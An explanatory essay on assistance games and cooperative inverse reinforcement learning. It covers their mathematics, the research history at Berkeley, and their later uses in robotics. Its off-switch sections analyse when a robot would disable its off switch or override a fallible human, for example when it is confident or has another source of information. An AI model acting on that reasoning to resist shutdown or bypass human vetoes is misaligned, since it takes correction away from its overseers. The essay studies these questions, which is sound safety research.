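# Assistance Games in Robotics and Cooperative AI, and What Became of Their Safety Purpose

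## What is an assistance game, and why should it make a machine safer?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, and the machine has to learn this from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's objective match what the people around it value. Its version, CIRL, has one person, one robot and a world that both can see in full. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) later described CIRL as the base case of a wider class of assistance games.

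The argument for safety is that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to let people interfere with it, if it takes their interference as information about the goal. A machine certain of its goal has a reason to stop them. How far this holds depends on details, and the games are small enough to work through by hand.

### Rewards, beliefs and goals

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each thing that might happen. In the usual design, a person writes the rule and the machine looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. But the rule may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. It collects the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. The machine is working correctly, and a better planner would only repeat the cycle faster.

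The standard setting for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell separates two easily confused parts of this setting, how the world responds to actions and what the goal is. With enough data, a machine can learn how the world responds by acting and observing what follows. But it cannot learn the goal this way unless it also assumes something about how people's goals show in their behaviour. For example, no amount of data about how dirt moves is enough to establish whether anybody minds dirt.

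In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the machine can't observe the state directly, as it can in an MDP. It gets only clues, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates that belief as clues arrive. A classic result is that the best action depends only on this belief, so the machine can forget the history that produced it.

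Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse of planning. It starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. This requires a human model, which is an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. A common model assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0, people act at random, so the machine learns nothing from them. As β grows, their choices approach perfect ones.

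Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea. In its human model, people who want coffee walk to the coffee machine 90% of the time, and people who want tea do so 20% of the time (perhaps because the kettle is next to it). When the owner walks to the coffee machine, the robot's estimate of the probability that the owner wants coffee rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

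Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it as its own. The obvious one is that a robot that infers a person's desire for coffee then wants coffee itself. The solution is to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and to let learning change only its estimate of what that reward is. The robot then makes coffee for the person without wanting any itself.

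The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and let it practise, even if its first cups were bad. To account for this, the model has to treat the person as a second decision-maker with their own reasons to teach.

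### The definition

A CIRL game consists of these elements:

- S, the set of world states, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It stays fixed throughout the game, and only the human sees it.
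- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward function. It gives one number for each combination of state, actions and θ, and that number goes to both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ. Both players know this distribution, so it also supplies the robot's first belief.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on rewards, so the human's behaviour is its only evidence about θ. Because the players receive identical payoffs, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, and the reward doesn't need separate terms to encourage this.

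*AssistanceZero* (2025) still defines an assistance game as having two players, a shared reward and a set of possible reward parameters. It traces the idea to both CIRL and the earlier "hidden-goal MDPs" of Alan Fern and colleagues. In a hidden-goal MDP, an assistant also infers a person's goal, but the person is part of the environment and has no reason to teach the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) keeps the shared reward and the private preference but uses a repeated game in which the preference can differ from round to round.

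Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to plan around everything the other may have seen. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use that fact to turn the two-player game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has only |S| × |Θ| states.

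It follows that there is a best pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depend on those and θ itself. The robot can keep its current probabilities and discard the record of what the human did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that both players know the starting distribution, so the human can work out what the robot currently believes and choose actions to change that belief.

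The reduction makes large games hard to solve, because a rule for the human must specify an action for each possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator already has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step, so realistic games need special algorithms. The coordinator is also hypothetical, since nobody can program the human half of the team, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The best pair of policies shows what a person and a robot could achieve if they agreed on a code beforehand, but a real person may be using a different code or none.

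### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the same paper shows why a person would teach the robot. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

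Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, one of each is worth 1.00, and two paperclips are worth 0.98. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects people to behave this way can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its belief is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and since it will get no more evidence, its best choice is to act as if θ were 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. Their real value to the human is 90 × 0.51, or 45.9.

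If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is close to the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human has given up 0.02 and the team's total has gone from 46.92 to 51.00. (Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, uses the same totals, in dollars, in the slides of Russell (2019), *Provably Beneficial AI*.)

Making two staples followed by 90 more is worth a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each item followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The second option is better once θ passes 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92, about 0.554. The human should therefore make one of each anywhere in that interval, whereas a person who considered only the immediate reward would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So the standard IRL assumption about demonstrations fails when the demonstrator is sensible and knows that a robot is learning.

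The example proves that teaching can help, but averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. Most values of θ amount to a clear preference, which two staples or two paperclips convey well enough. Richer tasks leave more to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot on a grid with several areas of reward. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of each run, and then the robot started again from a random square on its own. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The teaching demonstrator also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure in the study after the teaching demonstrations. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows how much good teaching helps but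 not whether people teach that way.

### The off switch

Nothing so far involves a machine that might resist control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, brought that in with a second and much smaller game. A robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is U. The human knows U. The robot has only a belief about it, and U may be negative. The robot moves first and has three choices:

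- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
- It can shut itself down. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for 0.

The payoffs are the human's, and the robot's objective is to make them as large as possible.

Suppose the human is rational and lets the robot proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is to say max(U, 0), so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U] and shutting down is worth 0. For every possible value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average cannot be lower than either alternative:

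E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than either acting immediately or switching itself off, because the human's decision gives it free information about the sign of U. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, compares this result to a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967: someone who maximises expected utility, and is sure to update correctly on what they learn, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

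Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and shutting down has a value of 0. Waiting for the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action if U = −10. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving the switch alone than by acting immediately, so its only objective gives it a reason to do so without a separate rule about obedience.

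This effect requires a robot that is uncertain about U and a person whose veto carries information about U. A machine that is unsure of its reward but cannot learn more behaves exactly as if the average were the true reward, like the robot with its 90 staples. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the robot should act at once.

People do make mistakes. Let the human choose wrongly with probability e, whichever way U falls. Waiting now earns 10 in the good case only when the human correctly approves, and loses 10 in the bad case when the human wrongly approves:

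0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so waiting pays only while e is below 0.4.

Suppose that after more observation the robot gives U = +10 a probability of 0.95, and the human's error rate, e, is 0.1. Acting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the robot should bypass the human. When the stakes are equal in size, as they are here, waiting beats acting only if e is smaller than the robot's own probability that the action is bad. The human therefore has to judge the case more reliably than the robot does, and this becomes harder as the robot learns and grows more confident that the action is good.

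| Robot's probability that U = +10 | Human error rate e | Act | Shut down | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |

The margin can be even smaller. Neth adapts Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice answers correctly. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, he should book without asking, even though there is a 10% chance that she does not want the room. The tolerance is so low because skipping a booking she wants loses 45 on average, while making one she doesn't want loses only 5.

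Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. They take the robot's belief about U to be a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and show that the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is σ² times a measure of how closely the human's approval follows U, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As in the table, the advantage of waiting grows with the robot's doubt and the human's reliability, and shrinks as the robot's opinion gets stronger. When the robot has no doubt, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the human's utilities by machine learning. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is fallible,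 it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

A machine should sometimes act without deferring to a human. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. In the model, a robot that bypasses the human at 0.95 confidence also serves the human better, with an expected value of 9 instead of 8.5. This holds only if 0.95 is the correct probability. A robot that reached that confidence through a faulty process would make the same calculation and override people. Neth and others have raised objections of this kind.

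A designer also can't simply make the robot very uncertain and leave it that way. In simulations with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at picking actions worth proposing, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's veto is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, get the information there, and then decide for itself whether to shut down.

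### Four features of the safety argument

Russell's slides reduce the approach to three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it does not know at first what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The off switch and the reason for worrying about it add two further commitments. The argument for safety has four features in all, and someone who borrows the model can keep some of them without the rest.

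1. *A hidden reward.* The machine works for a reward that depends on θ, and nobody gives it θ. A system with a fixed, known objective lacks this feature even if it is helpful.

2. *Human acts as evidence.* The machine updates its belief about θ when the person does something, whether that is a demonstration, a correction or a press of the switch. This requires a human model, and the conclusions the machine draws are only as good as that model.

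3. *A veto the machine could resist.* The person can stop the machine, the machine has some way of preventing this, and it does better by not using it. The CIRL definition contains no switch. A CIRL game has this feature only if someone builds the veto and the means of resisting it into the actions. If the person can always override the machine, there is nothing for the machine to defer about.

4. *An argument meant to hold for machines more capable than people.* Russell's premise is that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans do, and the off-switch paper suggests that its two players could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and all AI systems together. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, asks for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with no matter how well the machine solves it. Another of his slide decks has the slogan: Russell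 writes "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" This feature is a claim about what the game is for, and no symbol in the definition stands for it. A robot arm that works out which mug its owner is reaching for can have a hidden reward and treat every movement of the owner's hand as evidence, and its designers need not care whether the reasoning would survive in a machine cleverer than they are, because they can pull out the plug.

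## Why was it presented as both a safety theory and a robotics tool?

On the first page of the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that solving the value alignment problem matters both in the long term, for where AI is heading and how it will relate to humanity, and in the short term, for designing usable systems. For the long-term claim they cited *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy them in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. They then named self-driving cars, personal assistants and human-robot interaction as areas where machines need the right objectives.

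The paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who build a machine they can't easily interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Its conclusion returns to Wiener and proposes machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but also presents the model as "a framework in which to design HRI algorithms", where HRI is human-robot interaction. The paper also warns roboticists against misjudging how experienced users will teach a robot. As an example of how false assumptions about users expose faults in software, it cites an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients with overdoses in the 1980s.

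The paper built on earlier robotics research by two of its authors. Pieter Abbeel had helped develop apprenticeship learning, in which a robot learns a task from demonstrations, and the paper treats this as a special kind of CIRL game. Anca Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that an onlooker can tell what it is about to do. The paper's method for producing good demonstrations is similar, but with the human moving and the robot watching.

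But the project began with safety. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell recalled that he was a first-year doctoral student in robotics when his adviser came back from a sabbatical talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made alignment his main subject. In a later episode, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he said that CIRL came out of the group's first real attempt at alignment research.

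### Who paid for it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged funding from both AI safety organisations and ordinary research programmes. They thanked the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They also thanked the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, a Defense Sciences Office contract, and Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Hadfield-Menell also had a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. They did not say which funder paid for which part of the work, so the list is weak evidence about motives, but it does show that a project with a stated interest in the fate of humanity could get ordinary research money.

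CHAI's own funding had a much clearer purpose. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell to launch the centre at Berkeley, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It judged him more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It listed Abbeel and Dragan among the co-investigators and collaborators. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money.

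The research topics that Open Philanthropy listed for the centre included learning values from text and video, handling vague terms such as "health", and allowing for human inconsistency. No topic on the list was specific to robots. Conn (2016) reported the launch for the Future of Life Institute in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and described the aim as training "AI systems and robots" to understand what a person really wants.

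The grant's second aim was to build a field. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety research within machine learning and AI, and attract researchers who might otherwise work on something else. So it would have counted mainstream researchers taking up the centre's work as a success. It gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant, with $11,955,246 over five more years.

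### What reviewers would not have accepted

In June 2021 Hadfield-Menell said that part of the paper's motivation could not have passed peer review in 2015. He was speaking to Daniel Filan, another of Russell's doctoral students, who hosts a podcast on research into existential risk from AI. Hadfield-Menell was talking about something narrower than concern about existential risk, which the published paper did not hide, since it cites *Superintelligence* in its introduction.

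He had been explaining why ordinary IRL is a poor model of how people will instruct advanced machines. IRL assumes that people act as if no machine were watching, so the machine can learn from a sentence only how the person likes to talk, not the goal it describes. But people who write down goals for future AI systems choose their words based on what they expect the system to do with them. In his view, they are already the human players in an assistance game, though a much messier one than CIRL, with many people, changing rewards and a lot of hidden information.

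Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL makes it possible to study the limits of this deliberate communication. Filan replied that he had not got that from the paper. Hadfield-Menell agreed that it might not be there, and said it was part of the motivation, which was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

The limits he had in mind are mostly limits of human thought. Specifying a machine completely means specifying the right action for every observation it could receive, and people can't imagine most of those situations, let alone decide what they would want in them. These limits restrict everything a machine can learn about their values. He concluded that a machine's freedom of action, for instance how fast it changes the world, should depend on how much people have managed to tell it about their goals.

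This safety argument is considerably stronger than the one in the paper, and it is aimed at machines more capable than people. The paper contains only a hint of it. In the paperclip game, the human has only three actions to convey a finely graded preference, so even the best encoding leaves the robot partly ignorant of it. But the paper draws no conclusion about how cautious a machine should be when its teacher can't say enough. Hadfield-Menell was recalling what he thought reviewers would tolerate, so his remark can't establish what they would have done. It does mean that anyone who read only the paper missed part of what its first author thought it was for.

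### Dragan's "excuse"

In her December talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) was blunter about the role of robotics. She said that she had worked on alignment "initially through robotics because robots needed to be aligned", and that this was "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". She was introducing herself to an audience of safety researchers before announcing that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said she was moving because capabilities were increasing and it was time to work on alignment in industry too. The job covered current and later models, and both near-term and long-term risks.

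"Excuse" might suggest that the robotics was a cover story. Her fuller account, Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, doesn't bear that out. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, before *Superintelligence* appeared, she steered a robot by moving her own body in front of a motion sensor while the robot tried to work out which object she wanted it to pick up. That is already a hidden goal and a human act read as evidence. What came later was the worry about powerful optimisers. She dated it to 2015, just after Bostrom's book, and to watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. (That match was in March 2016, so her memory has run the two years together.)

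AlphaGo had a goal that anyone could write down, and she asked what would happen when similar optimising power was applied to goals that nobody could write down. Robots were improving slowly and were not what alarmed her. She recalled that a magazine cover showing a robot pouring her coffee had required a man to blow air while somebody poured liquid nitrogen. But robots and cars did provide concrete examples of goals that were hard to specify. She spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where somebody had to define passenger comfort and decide when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do.

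An interview from the time supports this account. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), Dragan said that AI agents should be uncertain about their objectives and treat human input as observations of the true one. She said that a sufficiently intelligent robot might find ways to prevent people from even telling it to turn off. She also described a general mistake that had shown up first in robotics, where roboticists had defined good motion without considering the people nearby and had assumed that people give perfect demonstrations. She expected to see similar errors "more and more in AI as a whole".

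However, in the Future of Life Institute's undated statement *Anca Dragan*, she called herself "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She worried that capable but narrow tools could have side effects catastrophic for society. She also listed a research interest in assistive agents that empower people without inferring their intentions, a safety project that doesn't use an assistance game.

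### Where the people went

Even if the papers often left out their safety purpose, it may still have motivated the researchers, and their careers are some evidence that it did. Two of Dragan's former students, Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fisac, became professors at MIT and Princeton, respectively. By December 2023, according to Dragan, both were running their own alignment groups.

As a student at Berkeley, Rohin Shah worked on what Dragan calls the house of cards problem. A person tells a robot to clean a room that contains an elaborate house of cards, but doesn't mention the cards. A house of cards survives only if people take care not to knock it over, so the robot can infer that somebody values it. The reward is still hidden from the robot, but the robot can now learn about it from what people have already done to the world as well as from what they are doing now.

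Shah now heads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Their list of two years' work includes monitoring the reasoning that models write out, controlling agents that might be misaligned, interpreting models' internal activity, and using debate between AI systems to help human judges. Shah still works on the safety problem that assistance games were meant to address, but the list does not include them.

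These are selected cases, and job titles reveal little about anyone's reasons. Dragan's former students have also gone to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Waymo and Meta, according to the biography in Underline's *Anca Dragan*. Official descriptions can also understate an interest in safety. Someone relying on CHAI's *Our People* would misjudge Dragan's motives, because it describes her entirely through human-robot interaction and doesn't mention safety. The same page puts AI safety last in a list of Abbeel's interests that starts with robotics and machine learning.

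Researchers seem to have conveyed much of the safety purpose in conversation. Filan credits many long talks with Hadfield-Menell, early in his own doctorate, with shaping his view of research on existential risk. A roboticist elsewhere who had only the paper would have found the definition, the theorems and one citation of Bostrom.

### A test bed, or a general model?

One reading of this history is that robotics was a test bed for making very capable AI safe. Such AI did not exist, and robots were the nearest available machines that had to work out what people wanted. Dragan's "excuse" fits this reading, as does her move to Google DeepMind once language models had become the more capable systems. In the abstract of a later talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan asked how what robotics had taught about learning rewards might transfer to large pretrained models.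 She reported that even a very small error in a machine's model of the human, in the wrong place, can ruin the reward it learns. This applies to both a robot arm and a chatbot trained on people's ratings.

Robots that struggled to pick things up could show whether a machine learns a hidden goal from human behaviour, but not whether a machine able to resist its owner would choose not to. Some of what they did test has also become easier. Dragan said that she used to fear a robot that didn't know people cared about the house of cards, and that Gemini, Google's language model, now does know. She now fears a system that understands what people would object to but optimises something else, because designers have no reliable way to turn that understanding into its objective.

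On the other reading, CIRL is a general account of machines that act for people, and catastrophic risk is one of the problems it applies to. Hadfield-Menell leaned toward this reading in the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview. He had come to see CIRL as a new definition of rationality for AI systems, one that counts the person and the robot as a single system. He said AI researchers have always written an objective, watched what the machine did, and then revised the objective. CIRL was an attempt to include this loop in the theory, which had left it out.

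Filan asked whether CIRL was meant for a machine with one narrow task, such as designing a computer chip, or for one that learns everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell answered that it was meant for both. The same mathematical definition covers both, with only the robot's actions, surroundings and prior beliefs changing. The chip designer has a small set of actions and a prior concentrated on, say, ten measures of a good chip, so its best policy is to ask only about chips. A machine that could act almost anywhere would have reason to learn about almost everything. He and his colleagues also used the theory for both safety and practical work. In the 2018 interview, he called the off-switch game a simple model of an existential risk setting and described their later work on inverse reward design as the same theory applied to practical tools. In that later work, a robot treats the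 reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and becomes unsure of that function on kinds of terrain the designer never considered.

The test-bed reading better explains why Hadfield-Menell changed subject and why Dragan later changed employer. It explains Dragan's early work less well, since she was studying how robots infer human goals before she was worried about catastrophe. The general-model reading better describes what the four authors published. The two readings also imply different obligations for later users. If robotics was a test bed, an engineer who used CIRL to build a better robot without asking whether the result would hold for a more capable machine left the work unfinished. If CIRL was a general model, that engineer used it exactly as the four authors had invited roboticists to in their conclusion.

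## Who took the model up, and what reasons did they give?

CHAI worked to get the model into the mainstream. Russell (2020) explained in *Progress Report 2020* that the centre sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. He wanted the model to become the normal approach there rather than stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. The centre also wanted its members to be open about their concern with risk when they published, so that other researchers would find it easier to share that concern, though researchers elsewhere could use the model without sharing it.

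In the four posted reviews of the 2016 CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reviewers treated it as research on learning from demonstrations or on cooperation between humans and robots. One wanted experiments with real data. Another liked the unifying framework but found the theorems straightforward. A third asked for real-world scenarios and a fuller explanation of the King Midas analogy (Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved). The fourth thought one proof was either wrong or unclear. None of them mentioned long-term risk. The Future of Life Institute, reporting on the conference where the paper appeared, listed it among the papers relevant to long-term AI safety.

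### Counting citations

Citation counts are weak evidence of which of these readings prevailed. Russell's report lists 519 citations for Hadfield-Menell's 33 publications as of September 2020, and links to his Semantic Scholar page. That total is now six years old, and the CIRL paper can account for only part of it. There seems to be no systematic study of why researchers cite the paper.

The closest study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), covers the wider field. Using a map that groups scientific papers by their citations to one another, Toner and Acharya looked for clusters with a lot of research on reward learning, meaning methods by which a machine learns what its objective should be. They found three clusters, with 4,039 papers in total, all within human-robot interaction. The most cited works were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations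 and two early papers on IRL, one co-written by Abbeel and the other by Russell. Abbeel and Russell, who wrote the CIRL paper with two others, were therefore already well known in this field for work unrelated to catastrophe.

Toner and Acharya knew of some researchers who worked on reward learning because goals are hard to specify. But much of the work seemed to them to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and they thought the label "AI safety" fit reward learning awkwardly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was in a different cluster, along with general writing on the risks and future of AI. The CIRL paper draws on both literatures, but papers in each mostly cite others in the same literature.

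This is only their impression from titles and abstracts, and it concerns a whole field rather than the people who cite CIRL. After some hesitation, they also included work on robots that simply imitate what they are shown. That work makes up most of the largest cluster, and including it probably makes researchers in the field look less interested in safety than a narrower definition would.

### Five papers from other groups

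Of five papers on machines that help people, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024), a doctoral thesis in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, takes the most from CIRL. Newman models chores such as loading a dishwasher as CIRL problems in which the hidden goal is the arrangement the person wants. If the robot puts a blue dish on the wrong shelf and the person moves it to the bottom one, the robot learns that blue things go there.

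Newman's reason for using the model is that people are particular about chores. For example, they argue online about how to load a dishwasher, even though manufacturers print instructions. His funders included the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the Paralyzed Veterans of America and Meta, but no AI safety organisation. He still had a connection to the founders through one of his examiners, Andrea Bajcsy, who had written a paper on misspecification with Dragan and Fisac.

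The thesis drops the part of CIRL that set it apart from ordinary IRL. Newman assumes that the person doesn't try to infer the robot's preferences, and he treats the person's policy as something he can't control. That leaves a POMDP with one decision-maker, the robot. Newman's simulated users put things where they want them, whereas the person in the paperclip game made one of each item because they knew what the robot would conclude from it. This is a sensible choice for loading a dishwasher, since few people want to plan how to teach a robot while they clear the table. The person can also correct any placement, and the robot can't resist because all it can do is place objects.

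Other researchers cite CIRL as related work but build a different game. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses the example of a person walking through a maze to a target that the machine can't identify. The machine helps by unlocking doors. It commits to a plan for the doors before each round, and the person then chooses the best route available. Some plans reveal more about the target than others. If only one corridor is open, the person has to take it whatever the target is, and the machine learns almost nothing. The paper shows that the machine can learn the reward efficiently when its choices have a large enough effect on the person's situation.

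Kleine Büning and colleagues say that the two players act at the same time in their setting but take turns in CIRL. The players do take turns in the CIRL paper's apprenticeship examples, but its definition has both act at every step. The more important difference is that in CIRL the person makes their own behaviour informative by teaching, whereas in the maze the machine sets up situations in which the person's behaviour reveals their preferences. Kleine Büning and colleagues state their aim as "successful and safe cooperation" between people and autonomous systems, which they say requires machines to learn preferences and adapt to human mistakes.

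Much of the same structure can appear without any citation. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, train simulated robot arms to feed, bathe and give drinks to simulated people. The person's reward is

r_H = r_task + r_pref

where r_task rewards finishing the job and r_pref covers how the robot does it. Some users mind spilled food most, and others mind being pressed too hard. The robot starts with only r_task, estimates from behaviour how much weight the person gives to each preference, and adds the estimated r_pref to its own reward. It ends up pursuing its best estimate of what the person wants, like a CIRL robot. But none of the paper's 36 references is to the CIRL paper.

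Qin and colleagues present this as a more realistic alternative to training the human and the robot on the same reward, because a real robot has no direct access to the human mind. CIRL addresses that objection by hiding the shared reward from the robot. On the feeding task, averaged over four kinds of user, their method raised the person's reward from 109.1 to 118.7 compared with a standard learning algorithm that knew only the task. The penalty for excessive force fell from 4.6 to 0.3. In bed bathing, the success rate rose from 15% to 60%. "Safety" here means not physically hurting the patient, for example with a spoon. All of these users were programs, so the results don't show how well the robot would understand a real person.

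Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, cite assistance games in order to reject one of their central assumptions. They observe that researchers have used the framework almost entirely for humans teaching robots, and they want an AI to teach humans. Their AI coach helps people learn to race drones by blending its own commands with the learner's:

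a = λ × (expert's action) + (1 − λ) × (learner's action)

At λ = 0 the learner flies alone, and at λ = 1 the coach has complete control. The coach can set a different λ for each control. The learner wants a fast lap now and is willing to rely on the coach. A coach with the same reward would take over whenever that made the lap faster, and the learner would learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the coach instead for how well the learner would fly without it. The hidden quantity θ is now the learner's skill, which the coach estimates from the learner's flying.

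They tested the coach on 33 people in a drone-racing simulator. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. This is a good argument against a helper designed to improve only the current lap, but a weaker one against assistance games in general. A person's θ could include wanting to fly well alone, and a machine that shared that reward would also have a reason to step back.

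This is also the only one of the five papers to give a long-term risk among its reasons. Wang and colleagues devote one sentence to connecting the loss of skill to "gradual disempowerment", a term from AI safety research for people gradually losing influence over the world as AI takes over what they used to do. Their design does the opposite of what people concerned about control usually want, since the machine can override the person completely and the person cannot veto the machine.

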